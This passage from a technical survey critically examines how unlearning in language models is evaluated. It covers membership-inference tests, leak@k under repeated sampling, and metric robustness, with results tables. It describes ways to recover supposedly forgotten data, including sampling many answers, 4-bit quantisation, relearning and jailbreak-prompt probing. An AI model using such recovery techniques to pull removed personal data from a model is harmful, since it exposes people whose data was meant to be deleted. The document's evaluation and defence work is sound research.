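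Successive deletion requests make the problem worse. Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, had a model unlearn five parts of TOFU one after another, using a version of NPO. Before each later part was unlearned, the model already gave that part's answers much lower probabilities than it had at the start. Applying the same amount of unlearning to text that the model has half forgotten can easily overshoot. NPO pushes less as the probability falls, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The texts people want deleted from one service may well resemble each other, and then each deletion lowers the next text's probability more.

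Forget Quality can miss over-suppression even though its comparison is two-sided, because truth ratios don't change when the probabilities of true and false answers fall by the same factor. A score based on Min-K% would change, so two tests can disagree about a model even when both compare it with a retrained one.

### When no retrained model exists

This standard is expensive to apply because it requires retraining. Hayes and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. LiRA needs many reference models, and even a simpler comparison would need more than one. In one image experiment, the researchers attacked 100 models that had unlearned the same image and differed only in the order of their training data. The attack missed ten of them, although its average predicted probability of membership was above 90%.

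Defenders can reply that a standard may be right even when checking it takes a lot of compute. A developer can test the unlearning method on smaller or finetuned models, where retraining is feasible, and then apply it to the large one. TOFU and MUSE work this way, but the results carry over only if the method behaves the same way at both scales.

Testers can also use held-out text to avoid retraining. If the developer set aside a random sample of documents before training, a model retrained without the forget set would have seen neither group, so an attack on it should have an AUC of about 0.5. The tester can compare the unlearned model with that figure. An AUC far from 0.5 is evidence of a trace, while an AUC near 0.5 shows only that this attack did not detect one.

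None of this is proof. Maini and colleagues cite work by Thudi and others showing that auditing unlearning is sometimes impossible, even with a record of the whole training run.

It is also debatable how much of the retrained model an unlearned one has to match. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, add a step that pushes the model's internal representations of forget text away from those of retain text, which retraining would not do. In most of their settings this brought PrivLeak closer to zero, and in one TOFU experiment its distance from zero fell from 62.0 to 3.7. They conclude that unlearned representations need not stay close to the retrained model's. That is reasonable if attackers can see only the model's outputs, but someone with the weights could perhaps detect the separation, and the unlearning would then fail under the strict definition.

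### Choosing the unseen texts

A membership test is reliable only if its non-members resemble the training text. Testers who don't have held-out data often use text published after the model's training cut-off, since the model can't have seen it. But newer text mentions different events, people and products, so an attack can separate the two groups by subject matter and appear to detect membership. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* that several studies reporting AUCs of around 0.8 chose their non-members this way.

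In a test of unlearning, this mistake can make a model wrongly fail or wrongly pass. If newer articles are harder for any model to predict, forgotten articles will look familiar by comparison even after perfect unlearning. A model that has over-suppressed the forgotten articles might give them as low a probability as the newer ones and pass. The calibrated thresholds for extraction carry a similar risk where the unseen passages are Wikipedia entries written after the cut-off.

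The news version of MUSE avoids the problem by dividing articles from the same period at random into forget, retain and held-out sets. PrivLeak's comparison with the retrained model also corrects for some of any remaining difference, since it affects both AUCs. A random split still leaves sampling error, and *EvoMU* (2026) warns that Min-K% results can vary a lot between random samples. Testers should therefore repeat the comparison on several splits before drawing strong conclusions from a difference of a few points.

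Random splits are rarely possible for a single person's data, because there is no natural set of unseen texts to compare with one patient's record or one customer's emails. An invented record may differ from the real one in ways that the attack detects.

### What a failed attack proves

When an attack can't identify the forgotten texts, either the texts have left no trace or the attack is too weak to find it. For large pretrained models, the second is a serious possibility. In controlled tests, where the texts the model trained on and the texts it didn't come from the same source, attacks that need little compute often do barely better than guessing.

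To find out whether the attacks or the models were responsible, Hayes and colleagues ran LiRA at a much larger scale than anyone had before. Their tests did not involve unlearning. They trained over 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters on web text. With 128 reference models per attack and one pass through the training data, LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 at every model size. The AUC was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. How easily LiRA identified a text was also unrelated to how easily the text could be extracted.

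Repetition made membership much easier to detect. Training a 44-million-parameter model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. Unlearning benchmarks finetune their models on the forget set several times (five in MUSE), which helps explain why an attack that takes little compute can separate members from non-members almost perfectly in the original model. The same attack might fail to detect an article that a model was trained on only once among billions of others, even before any unlearning.

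A tester should therefore run the attack on the original model first. If its AUC there is 0.55, an AUC of 0.50 after unlearning is almost no evidence of removal. If the AUC falls from nearly 1 to the retrained model's level, unlearning has at least removed the signal that this attack uses. Even then, the trace may only be hidden. Dorna and colleagues cite a model that passed PrivLeak but failed it after quantisation.

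A successful attack is much stronger evidence if the non-members are comparable. It shows that the unlearned model still differs from one that never saw the text, but not whether anyone could extract the text.

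## Whether sampling brings out text that greedy decoding does not

Most published claims of successful unlearning are based on tests that use greedy decoding. If sampling brings out the supposedly forgotten text when greedy decoding does not, many of those claims are wrong. Reisizadeh and colleagues presented what they describe as the first large-scale study of this question at ICML 2026.

For TOFU, the researchers used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and had it unlearn 20 of the 200 authors. For the news version of MUSE, they used the larger Llama-2-7B and 100 questions about the forgotten articles. They drew 200 answers to each question and calculated leak@k, the expected score of the most revealing of k answers, for k up to 128. They repeated this with temperatures and top-p limits of 0.2, 0.8 and 1, and also ran greedy decoding.

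The tested methods include GradDiff, NPO, RMU and some newer ones. SimNPO drops NPO's comparison with the original model, and BLUR-NPO ranks the forget and retain objectives instead of adding them. LoUK comes from *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*.

### The rise on TOFU

The table shows TOFU results for greedy decoding and for plain sampling, with temperature and top-p both at 1. An entailment classifier marked each answer right or wrong, so a score of 0.5 at k = 8 means that, on average, at least one of eight answers would be correct for half the questions. NPO+ENT, PMC and RULE, discussed below, are attempts to prevent leaks under sampling.

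| Model | Greedy | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 128 | Difference from retrained model at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.343 | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 | +0.264 |
| GradDiff | 0.295 | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 | +0.213 |
| NPO+ENT | 0.252 | 0.246 | 0.514 | 0.764 | +0.142 |
| NPO | 0.190 | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 | +0.123 |
| Retrained | 0.083 | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 | 0 |
| LoUK | not given | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.602 | −0.020 |
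| BLUR-NPO | 0.095 | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 | −0.070 |
| PMC | not given | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.149 | −0.473 |
| RULE-GradDiff | not given | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 | −0.581 |

NPO's score rises from 0.206 with one answer to 0.745 with 128 answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude from results like this that almost all existing methods fail to make a model forget.

The retrained model never saw the answers, yet its score also rises, from 0.169 to 0.622. About 0.45 of NPO's 0.54 increase therefore appears even without training on the answers. The excess over the retrained model's score is the better measure of leakage. For NPO, this excess is 0.04 with one answer and peaks at 0.13 with 64. BLUR-NPO scores below the retrained model at every k.

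The paper does not discuss the rise in the retrained model's score. Its criterion for successful unlearning is a small leak@1 and a score that grows slowly with k. By that criterion, retraining from scratch would look like a poor method.

Some of the retrained model's correct answers must be guesses, and some TOFU questions are easy to guess. One asks how the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa identifies in terms of gender, and the expected answer, that she is part of the LGBTQ+ community, can be guessed from the question. The scores suggest that the correct answers cluster on certain questions. The chance that two independent answers to the same question are both correct is 2 × leak@1 − leak@2, which for the retrained model is 2 × 0.169 − 0.236, or 0.102. Once the model has answered a question correctly, it therefore has about a 60% chance of doing so again, compared with 17% for answers overall. Questions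 it answers that reliably are either easy to guess or leniently scored.

### What greedy decoding had already shown

On TOFU, NPO's unlearning looked incomplete under greedy decoding. NPO scored 0.190, more than twice the retrained model's 0.083. The original model scored 0.343, so 41% of the gap between the original and retrained models remained after unlearning. With sampling, 31% of the gap remained for one answer and 47% for 128. The two tests give broadly similar estimates of how much NPO removed when both use the retrained model as the baseline.

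Reisizadeh and colleagues also compared greedy decoding with sampling on individual questions. Under greedy decoding, the NPO model leaked nothing on 81% of the questions, but when they sampled from it, 10.7% of its answers to those questions were correct. On the other 19%, sampling lowered the share of correct answers from 100% to 62.4%. These changes nearly cancel, so the average over all questions barely moves, and the researchers argue that it therefore hides new leaks.

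The 10.7% is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model's score can only go up on questions selected because it just got them wrong. The paper doesn't give the same breakdown for the retrained model, which never saw the answers, but its averages imply a minimum. The retrained model got 8.3% of questions right under greedy decoding and 16.8% of sampled answers right overall. Even if sampling always reproduced its correct greedy answers, it must have been right at least 9.3% of the time on the remaining questions, which is nearly as much "new" leakage as NPO's 10.7%.

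Oddly, sampling doubled the retrained model's average score, while no other model's average moved by more than 3.5 percentage points. If a model's probabilities are a good guide to how often it is right, its top guess should be correct at least as often as a random draw. Perhaps this model's probabilities are a poor guide, or sampling produces vaguer answers that the classifier accepts. The exact size of the excess will remain uncertain until someone repeats the measurement with several retrained models.

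Averages can also hide leaks. One question is about the field Ji-Yeon Park's books focus on, and the true answer is leadership. At a temperature of 0.8, NPO and BLUR-NPO each named leadership in the most revealing of their 128 answers, while the retrained model's most revealing answer still said psychology. BLUR-NPO has a lower average score than the retrained model, yet it leaked a fact that the retrained model did not guess. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such leaks happen, but comparing the two models question by question would show that.

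Right-or-wrong scoring may also miss partial leaks. Asked to name the author born in Tel Aviv, BLUR-NPO gave "Yossi Ben-David" as its most revealing answer. The true name is Moshe Ben-David, and the paper counts the answer as successful unlearning. The surname could be a lucky guess, or the model could still remember it.

### News questions

Scores on the news benchmark are even higher. Each score is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer, again sampled with temperature and top-p at 1. The last column gives the average score on questions about articles the model was supposed to keep.

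| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 64 | k = 128 | Retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| SimNPO | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| NPO | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| GradDiff | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| RULE-NPO | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.20 |

With 128 answers per question, NPO, SimNPO and GradDiff score almost the same as the original model. This may not mean that they forgot almost nothing, because the paper's examples suggest that the retrained model, which has no row in the table, would score well too. When asked how much data a group of hackers stole from a Russian weapons-maker, the retrained model produced the correct figure, 100 gigabytes, among its 128 answers. It also gave the right number of job cuts at Vodafone, 11,000.

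A model could easily guess a round number like a hundred gigabytes. Eleven thousand job cuts is harder to guess, but an article in the retain set may also have reported that figure, so a model that states it isn't necessarily leaking text from the forget set.

The score also does not penalize extra text, so a rambling answer that contains the right number by chance gets full marks. Such a chance match is much more likely with 128 attempts.

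### Why top-p seemed to matter more than temperature

On TOFU, when the researchers raised the temperature to 1 but kept top-p at 0.2, the scores stayed nearly flat however many answers they drew. Raising top-p to 1 while keeping the temperature at 0.2 produced clear leaks. On the news questions, both settings had an effect, but top-p had the larger one. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that leakage depends mainly on top-p.

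The result probably depends heavily on the chosen top-p and temperature. With top-p at 0.2, sampling keeps only the most likely token whenever that token's probability exceeds 0.2, which is true at most positions in a fluent answer. A temperature of 1 therefore has almost no effect.

In Case A above, the true first token has a probability of 0.30 and its rival has 0.45. With top-p at 0.2, only the rival can be sampled, so the true answer never appears. With top-p at 1 and a temperature of 0.2, the true token still has a chance of about 12% if no other token comes close, and at least one of 128 answers will almost certainly start with it. But a top-p of 0.2 is practically greedy decoding, so this comparison exaggerates how much top-p matters. A fairer comparison would use only top-p values high enough to leave several tokens available.

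### Whether the ranking of methods survives

The same researchers report that the rank of almost every method on almost every benchmark stays the same as the temperature, top-p and k change, and matches its rank under greedy decoding. If so, greedy decoding is good enough for choosing between methods.

The TOFU table partly supports this. BLUR-NPO, NPO, NPO+ENT and GradDiff rank in that order, best first, both under greedy decoding and with 128 answers. But LoUK and BLUR-NPO change places. With one answer, LoUK scores 0.049 and BLUR-NPO 0.109 (lower is better), while with 128 answers LoUK scores 0.602 and BLUR-NPO 0.552. LoUK is still slightly better at 64 answers, so a tester who stopped there would choose a different method from one who continued to 128. The fitted growth rates are nearly the same (0.141 for LoUK and 0.135 for BLUR-NPO), although LoUK's score rises twice as much as BLUR-NPO's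 between 64 and 128 answers.

Sampling also changes how BLUR-NPO compares with the retrained model. Its greedy score is slightly higher than the retrained model's, which suggests a small remaining leak, but its sampled scores are all lower. This matters more than two methods swapping ranks, because it changes whether BLUR-NPO appears to have removed enough.

Greedy decoding and sampling can also rank models differently when no unlearning is involved. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* compared Pythia 1B with GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same collection of text. Greedy decoding extracted more training emails from Pythia, but sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo for any given number of samples and required probability of success. According to the paper, someone who relied on greedy decoding would wrongly conclude that Pythia was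 the riskier model.

### Evidence that guessing explains less easily

Names from the Harry Potter novels are harder to guess than the facts in many TOFU questions. Scholten and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 unlearned with the Who's Harry Potter method. They asked it questions about the novels and counted an answer as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. Greedy decoding suggested that the information was gone, but under sampling, the upper bound on the probability of a leak was above 10% for 38% of the questions.

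At the researchers' standard setting of 1,024 answers per question and a 1% risk of error, an upper bound of 10% corresponds to about 80 leaking answers, so the bound is not high merely because the sample is small. A user who asked such a question ten times would have a better than even chance of seeing the keyword.

This is the clearest case of an unlearned model that passed a test with greedy decoding but failed one with sampling. The result still lacks a baseline, because nobody has a copy of Llama 2 trained without any text about Harry Potter.

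The TOFU experiments in the same paper are less convincing. They used Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, with top-p sampling at 0.9. For gradient ascent and GradDiff, the sampled answers' average word-overlap score matched the greedy score, but individual scores varied a lot. The researchers treat this variation as evidence of substantial leakage. Word overlap can also vary because the model phrases a wrong answer in different ways, so confirming leakage would require checking whether the high-scoring answers contain the facts.

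A model is much less likely to produce a long passage by guessing. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* tested Pythia models that had not undergone unlearning on 10,000 emails from their training data. The maximum in the table is the largest share of emails that top-k sampling could extract with enough attempts.

| Model | Greedy extraction | Maximum with sampling | Difference in points | Ratio |
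|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% | 7.7 | 7.0 |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% | 13.0 | 5.2 |

The researchers' claim that greedy decoding underestimates extraction more for larger models is true in percentage points but not as a ratio, which falls from 7.0 to 5.2. Larger models need fewer attempts. The 12B model needed 40 samples to exceed its own greedy rate with a 90% chance of success per email, while a 1B model needed 150.

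The researchers also tested phone numbers that appear repeatedly in the training data, prompting the model with the text before each number. The gap between greedy decoding and sampling widened with more repetitions. This matters for deletion requests because someone's phone number may appear on many web pages.

However, sampling doesn't always find more than greedy decoding. For Pythia 2.8B, 17 attempts were barely enough to match the greedy rate, even when an email counted as extracted if it had a 50% chance of appearing in at least one attempt. If a service limited users to fewer than ten attempts and an email counted only if extraction was nearly certain, the rate would be close to zero.

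The comparison with unseen emails showed that guessing explains very little of what sampling extracts here. So an exact match on a long passage after a few hundred samples is good evidence of memory, whereas a correct short answer on TOFU often isn't. But these models hadn't unlearned anything, so someone would have to run the same test on an unlearned model and a retrained one to find out how much of a forgotten passage sampling recovers.

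### A newer test with sampling as an attack

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, use sampling as one of three ways to recover forgotten knowledge. They tested six unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two larger Qwen models, with facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter novels. They conclude that unlearned knowledge remains highly vulnerable to recovery attacks, which extends the concern to newer and larger models than those in the leak@k study.

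Their recovery rate is the share of successfully forgotten questions that the model answers correctly after an attack. It has the same weakness as the 10.7% figure for NPO, because the model starts at zero on these questions by construction and any correct guess counts as recovery.

Some of the questions Qian and colleagues use are also easy to guess. They include questions that need two facts, because a model might fail a direct question but still use the forgotten fact in its reasoning. One asks on which continent Louis Joseph held citizenship, without mentioning France. A model that no longer knew his nationality could still guess Europe, and several samples would make a correct guess very likely. Qian and colleagues find that the answers to such questions are often easier to recover than the answers to direct ones. This could be a sign of hidden knowledge, or it could be because there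 are far fewer continents than countries to guess from. Comparison with a model retrained without the forgotten data would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Making the answers less varied

Scholten and colleagues propose an entropy method meant to prevent leaks by making unlikely answers to forgotten questions rarer. They add a rule that switches to greedy decoding when the model's average confidence in an answer exceeds 0.9. Confidence rose mainly on forgotten questions during training, so the rule should leave most other answers as varied as before.

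In their TOFU experiments, the variation in word overlap fell towards zero as they increased the weight on entropy. The damage to the model's other abilities was small but not always negligible. At the highest weight, its utility score fell from 0.503 to 0.469 when it had to forget ten authors, and from 0.503 to 0.492 when it had to forget twenty.

The method works only if the most likely answer does not contain the secret. If it does, concentrating probability on that answer makes the model more likely to reveal the secret.

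In the leak@k study, NPO with the entropy term (NPO+ENT in the table) leaked slightly more than NPO alone at every k. This may not be a fair test of the idea, because Reisizadeh and colleagues trained NPO+ENT with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, while the settings they list for NPO on TOFU use 10⁻⁵. A smaller learning rate changes the model less at each step, and NPO+ENT had already forgotten less under greedy decoding. Their version also has no term to keep other answers varied, and they don't mention the switch to greedy decoding.

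### RULE and the risk of overshooting

Reisizadeh and colleagues propose RULE, a method that trains the model not to produce the text it still leaks after an initial round of unlearning on TOFU.

1. The model generates 20 answers to each forgotten question and five to each question it should still be able to answer.
2. The entailment classifier selects the correct answers from both groups.
3. The selected answers to forgotten questions join the forget set, and the others join the retain set.
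4. The model goes through five more epochs of unlearning, and the cycle repeats until it has run three times.

The whole process takes about two hours, compared with ten minutes for the initial unlearning. It targets wordings missing from the original forget set, which addresses a weakness of training against one reference answer.

Combined with GradDiff, RULE reduces leak@128 on TOFU to 0.041. The retrained model scores 0.622, so RULE hasn't made the model behave as if it had never seen the authors in TOFU. A model with no knowledge of them would sometimes guess correctly, but the RULE model almost never does. When each model gives a single answer, the RULE model is correct about 170 times less often than the retrained one. This is strong evidence of over-suppression, although the paper doesn't include a membership test that would measure it directly.

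An unlearned model can reveal a removed answer by never giving it. Suppose a question has four plausible answers and a retrained model gives each of them a quarter of the time. If the unlearned model gives only three of them in 128 attempts, the person asking can work out that the developer removed the fourth.

Over-suppression can also make a model less useful. *Divergence Decoding* (Merchant and Levy, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to test how well a language model would have made decisions at the time of the 2008 financial crisis, and so has to make it forget the crisis. If the true expectation of a recession at the time was 20%, the model should assign it a probability of about 20%. An over-suppressed model would assign a lower probability, making the test misleading.

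For a developer who only wants to stop users from seeing a secret, RULE's low score may be acceptable or even desirable. But there are two reasons to doubt that the result would hold outside this benchmark. The classifier that selects the training answers also grades the final ones, so the model could learn to phrase a leak in ways the classifier rejects. The same classifier selects the retained answers, which may help explain why RULE scores 0.397 on retained questions, above the original model's 0.369 and the retrained model's 0.382.

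RULE also trains on the TOFU questions used to test it. On the news benchmark, the researchers had GPT-4o write separate training questions and checked that none overlapped with the test. RULE lowered leak@128 only from BLUR-NPO's 0.79 to 0.68, and the score on retained articles fell from 0.24 to 0.20. The benchmarks differ in other ways, but the smaller gain suggests that much of the TOFU result comes from training on the test questions. In their conference abstract, Reisizadeh and colleagues call RULE an initial step.

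Partial model collapse (PMC) repeatedly trains the model on those of its own answers that a separate model prefers, and doesn't need the true answers. Its leak@128 of 0.149 is also far below the retrained model's, and it scores only 0.235 on retained questions, so it loses much more of what the model should keep.

Merchant and Levy aim for the retrained model's score instead of zero. They take two small models, one trained on the forget and retain sets and the other on the retain set alone, and use the difference between their logits to adjust the large model's. If ℓ_P is a token's logit in the large model, and ℓ_p and ℓ_q are its logits in the small models with and without the forget set, the adjusted logit is

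ℓ_P + α(ℓ_q − ℓ_p),

where α controls the strength of the adjustment. A token that only the first small model favours becomes less likely, while a token that both favour equally keeps its logit. An ordinary guess can therefore survive. They can also train the large model to imitate the adjusted predictions, so that it no longer needs the small ones.

On TOFU, the version trained this way matched the retrained model's leak@k. The match is less surprising because one of the small models is itself a retrained model. But small models take much less compute to retrain than large ones, and the result shows that a method can perform well under repeated sampling without reducing the score to zero.

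## Which metrics track what a model still holds

A useful forgetting score separates models that hold the content from models that do not. We can't check this on an ordinary unlearned model, because we don't know what it still holds. Dorna and colleagues therefore tested 12 scores on models whose training they controlled, then made small changes to a large set of unlearned models to see whether each score stayed stable.

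### Sixty models with a known history

The researchers finetuned 60 copies of Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU data. Thirty were trained on facts about 20 authors: ten on the original questions and answers, ten on paraphrased answers and ten on biographies. The other thirty were not trained on those facts. Ten of them were trained only on the remaining authors, ten also on the questions with wrong answers, and ten also on biographies of celebrities. Each group of ten covered five learning rates and two training lengths. Because the models vary this much, a metric cannot perform well just by detecting one wording.

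The researchers define a score's faithfulness as its AUC for telling the two sets of 30 models apart. ROUGE's faithfulness was 0.79, so in about one in five pairs with one model from each set, ROUGE is higher for the model that never saw the facts.

None of these 60 models had undergone unlearning, so faithfulness does not measure whether a score can detect knowledge that unlearning has hidden. To test that, the researchers measured what they call robustness, using roughly 400 models produced by eight unlearning methods. For each score, they kept only the models that counted as unlearned by that score and had lost no more than 20% of their general usefulness.

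One change was quantisation to 4 bits. If m is the score before quantisation and m′ the score after it, with higher values meaning more knowledge, then

Q = min(m / m′, 1).

A score that rises from 0.2 to 0.4 gets a Q of 0.5. Quantisation adds no information, so the rise suggests that the score had missed something. The other change was relearning, here one epoch of training on the forget set. The formula compares the rise in the unlearned model's score, Δᵤ, with the rise in the retrained model's, Δᵣ:

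R = min(Δᵣ / Δᵤ, 1).

If the retrained model gains 0.2 and the unlearned model gains 0.4, R is 0.5. The table's overall score combines faithfulness and both kinds of robustness using harmonic means, so it is low if any of them is low. The truth ratio used here is a variant that rises as the model gives the true answer more probability relative to false ones.

| Score | Faithfulness | Quantisation | Relearning | Overall |
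|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction Strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact Memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE with paraphrases | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Membership: zlib | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
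| ROUGE with a jailbreak prompt | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Membership: Min-K% | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Membership: loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Membership: Min-K%++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

How well a metric performs does not depend only on whether it uses greedy decoding or probabilities. Extraction Strength and ROUGE both use greedy decoding, but they rank first and eighth. The loss attack uses the same information as probability but separates the two sets of models much better, probably because its comparison with unseen answers cancels out some of the differences in models' general confidence.

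The quantisation column favours metrics whose scores never get close to zero. An answer gets some ROUGE credit just for repeating the question, so its score might rise from 0.40 to 0.45, which gives a Q of 0.89. The same increase in the answer's probability, from 0.05 to 0.10, gives a Q of 0.5. Part of ROUGE's 0.93 may therefore come from its high floor.

Small gaps in the faithfulness column mean little. With 30 models on each side, an AUC of 0.92 has a standard error of almost 0.04 even if the models are independent, and these aren't, because each group of ten shares the same training data.

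### What a small model and invented facts can establish

The advantage of this design is that we know which models were trained on the facts. A metric that often fails to distinguish models trained on the facts for five or ten epochs from models never trained on them is unlikely to do better on subtler cases, so ROUGE's 0.79 counts against it.

A high figure is less informative, because the 60 models either trained on the facts or did not, whereas an unlearned model may hold only some of the facts, or hold them weakly. All the models have about a billion parameters, and they learned the facts in a short finetuning run instead of from scattered mentions in a pretraining corpus. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) studied facts from pretraining, and its abstract on the site of MATS, a research and mentoring programme, suggests that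 tests on finetuned facts may make unlearning look more robust than it is.

The 12 scores also leave out repeated sampling, so the table can't tell a tester whether leak@k would beat Extraction Strength.

### When quantisation reverses the verdict

The membership scores' poor results under quantisation fit an earlier finding. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhiwei Zhang, Fali Wang and others stored unlearned models at lower precision. According to Dorna and colleagues, a model that had passed the PrivLeak test for unlearning could then fail it.

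Rounding is the likely cause. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so if unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.32, both will probably round to the same value and the change will disappear. Low learning rates move weights less, and Dorna and colleagues note that quantisation is most effective on models unlearned at low rates.

*Reversing unlearning with compression techniques*, a LessWrong post, says that Zhang's team recovered a substantial fraction of the forgotten knowledge with 4-bit quantisation. The post also reports a replication on TOFU with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and extends the work to pruning, which removes the smallest weights. The authors described in TOFU are invented, so a recovered fact cannot come from pretraining. But the post says TOFU has 450 authors instead of 200, so its details need checking.

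Lee, Kim and Jo reran the comparison on 150 unlearned models with revised formulas. Their objection is that the original ones penalise a score only for rising too much. If quantisation garbles a model's writing and ROUGE falls from 0.4 to 0.2, Q is still a perfect 1. They therefore penalise movement in both directions:

Q = 1 − |m′ − m| / (|m′| + |m|)

R = 1 − |Δᵤ − Δᵣ| / (|Δᵤ| + |Δᵣ|).

The same fall now gives a Q of 0.67. The table shows some of their results. Its last row gives the loss attack's AUC, rescaled by its distance from the retrained model's AUC, much as in PrivLeak.

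| Score | Faithfulness | Quantisation | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction Strength | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 | 0.875 |
| Probability | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.642 | 0.786 |
| Exact Memorization | 0.817 | 0.984 | 0.605 | 0.782 |
| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 | 0.542 |
| ROUGE | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.203 | 0.456 |
| Membership: loss | 0.902 | 0.935 | 0.519 | 0.767 |
| Membership: loss, relative to the retrained model | 0.891 | 0.719 | 0.663 | 0.778 |

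Extraction Strength is again the best of the metrics that use only a model's outputs. ROUGE and the truth ratio score much lower because of relearning. For a single model, an R of 0.203 could mean that the unlearned model's ROUGE rose about nine times as much as the retrained model's. Many models that had counted as unlearned under ROUGE were evidently recovering the answers, while the retrained model was learning them for the first time.

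The loss attack's result under quantisation has risen from 0.48 to 0.935, which the new formula cannot fully explain. If a score doubles, the old formula gives 0.5 and the new one 0.67. On the same models, a mean of 0.48 under the old formula corresponds to at most 0.65 under the new one, so much of the difference must come from the models. Dorna and colleagues quantised only models unlearned at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, while Lee, Kim and Jo also included higher rates. Membership scores may therefore be fragile mainly when unlearning has barely changed the weights.

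The attack's stability falls to 0.719 when its result is expressed relative to the retrained model, as it is in PrivLeak. A developer who plans to release a quantised model should therefore run PrivLeak on the quantised version.

### Looking inside the model

Lee, Kim and Jo also propose the Unlearning Depth Score, which does not depend on the unlearned model's own output. It uses activation patching, which copies one model's hidden activations into another while both process the same text. Computing the score requires the original, retrained and unlearned models.

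1. The tester feeds the question and true answer to the original model and records the log-probabilities of the tokens that state the fact, such as "historical fiction".
2. The tester copies the retrained model's activations at one layer into the original model, at the positions that predict those tokens, and lets the original model's later layers finish the calculation. The average log-probability falls by some amount Δ₁, which measures what the original model has at that layer and the retrained model lacks.
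3. The tester does the same with the unlearned model's activations, which gives a fall of Δ₂.
4. The ratio Δ₂ / Δ₁, limited to the range from 0 to 1, is the share of the knowledge that unlearning erased at that layer.

The final score averages these ratios over the layers, weighted by Δ₁, and skips layers where Δ₁ is 0.05 or less. In one example, the unlearned model had been trained to answer "I don't know". At layer 13, the retrained model's activations lowered the log-probability of "historical fiction" by 1.299 and the unlearned model's activations lowered it by 0.299, so unlearning had erased about 23% of the knowledge at that layer.

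Partial retraining gives a good check on the depth score's scale. Models retrained without 10%, 50% and 100% of the facts to be forgotten scored 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00, respectively. In the comparison with other metrics, the depth score beat Extraction Strength overall, with 0.971 for faithfulness, 0.968 under quantisation and 0.900 under relearning. But Lee, Kim and Jo designed both the depth score and the revised robustness formulas, and they tested the score only on TOFU.

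A score can be unreliable even when it is computed from a model's internal activations. The logit lens, a simpler technique, passes the activations at each layer straight through the original model's output layer and reads off the probabilities. For "historical fiction" it gave an erasure score of 0.801, compared with a depth score of 0.209. Unlearning had changed the activations enough that this direct readout failed, but the original model's later layers could still use them. Another internal measure, which compares the overall geometry of the activations, had a faithfulness of only 0.648, worse than ROUGE.

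The next table compares the depth score with membership results for one chosen configuration of each method. The membership score combines four attacks, and a score of 1 means they give the same results as on the retrained model. Of the methods not yet described, AltPO trains the model to give plausible false answers, IdkDPO and IdkNLL train it to say "I don't know", and UNDIAL lowers the true token's logit and trains the model to imitate the adjusted output.

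| Method | Membership score | Depth score |
|---|---|---|
| AltPO | 0.952 | 0.816 |
| NPO | 0.875 | 0.619 |
| SimNPO | 0.816 | 0.739 |
| GradDiff | 0.789 | 0.515 |
| IdkDPO | 0.757 | 0.686 |
| RMU | 0.711 | 0.667 |
| UNDIAL | 0.091 | 0.871 |
| IdkNLL | 0.000 | 0.251 |

The membership and depth scores both put AltPO near the top and IdkNLL at the bottom. They differ on NPO, which ranks second on membership but has a depth score below 0.77, the threshold that best separates models trained with the facts from those trained without them. An outsider running membership attacks on the NPO model would find little trace of the forgotten answers, although much of the knowledge is still in its activations.

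UNDIAL has the highest depth score of the eight but almost the lowest membership score. One possible reason for the mismatch is over-suppression, which the depth score cannot detect because it is capped at 1. The depth score also covers only the tokens that state the fact, while the attacks score the whole answer, so the trace they detect could be in the surrounding words. Lee, Kim and Jo don't investigate which explanation is right.

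An average can hide large differences between question types within one model. In one IdkNLL model, yes-or-no questions had a mean depth score of 0.624, while every other type scored below 0.05. The researchers suggest that "I don't know" works as a kind of denial when the true answer is "yes", but has no such relation to a person's name or a book title.

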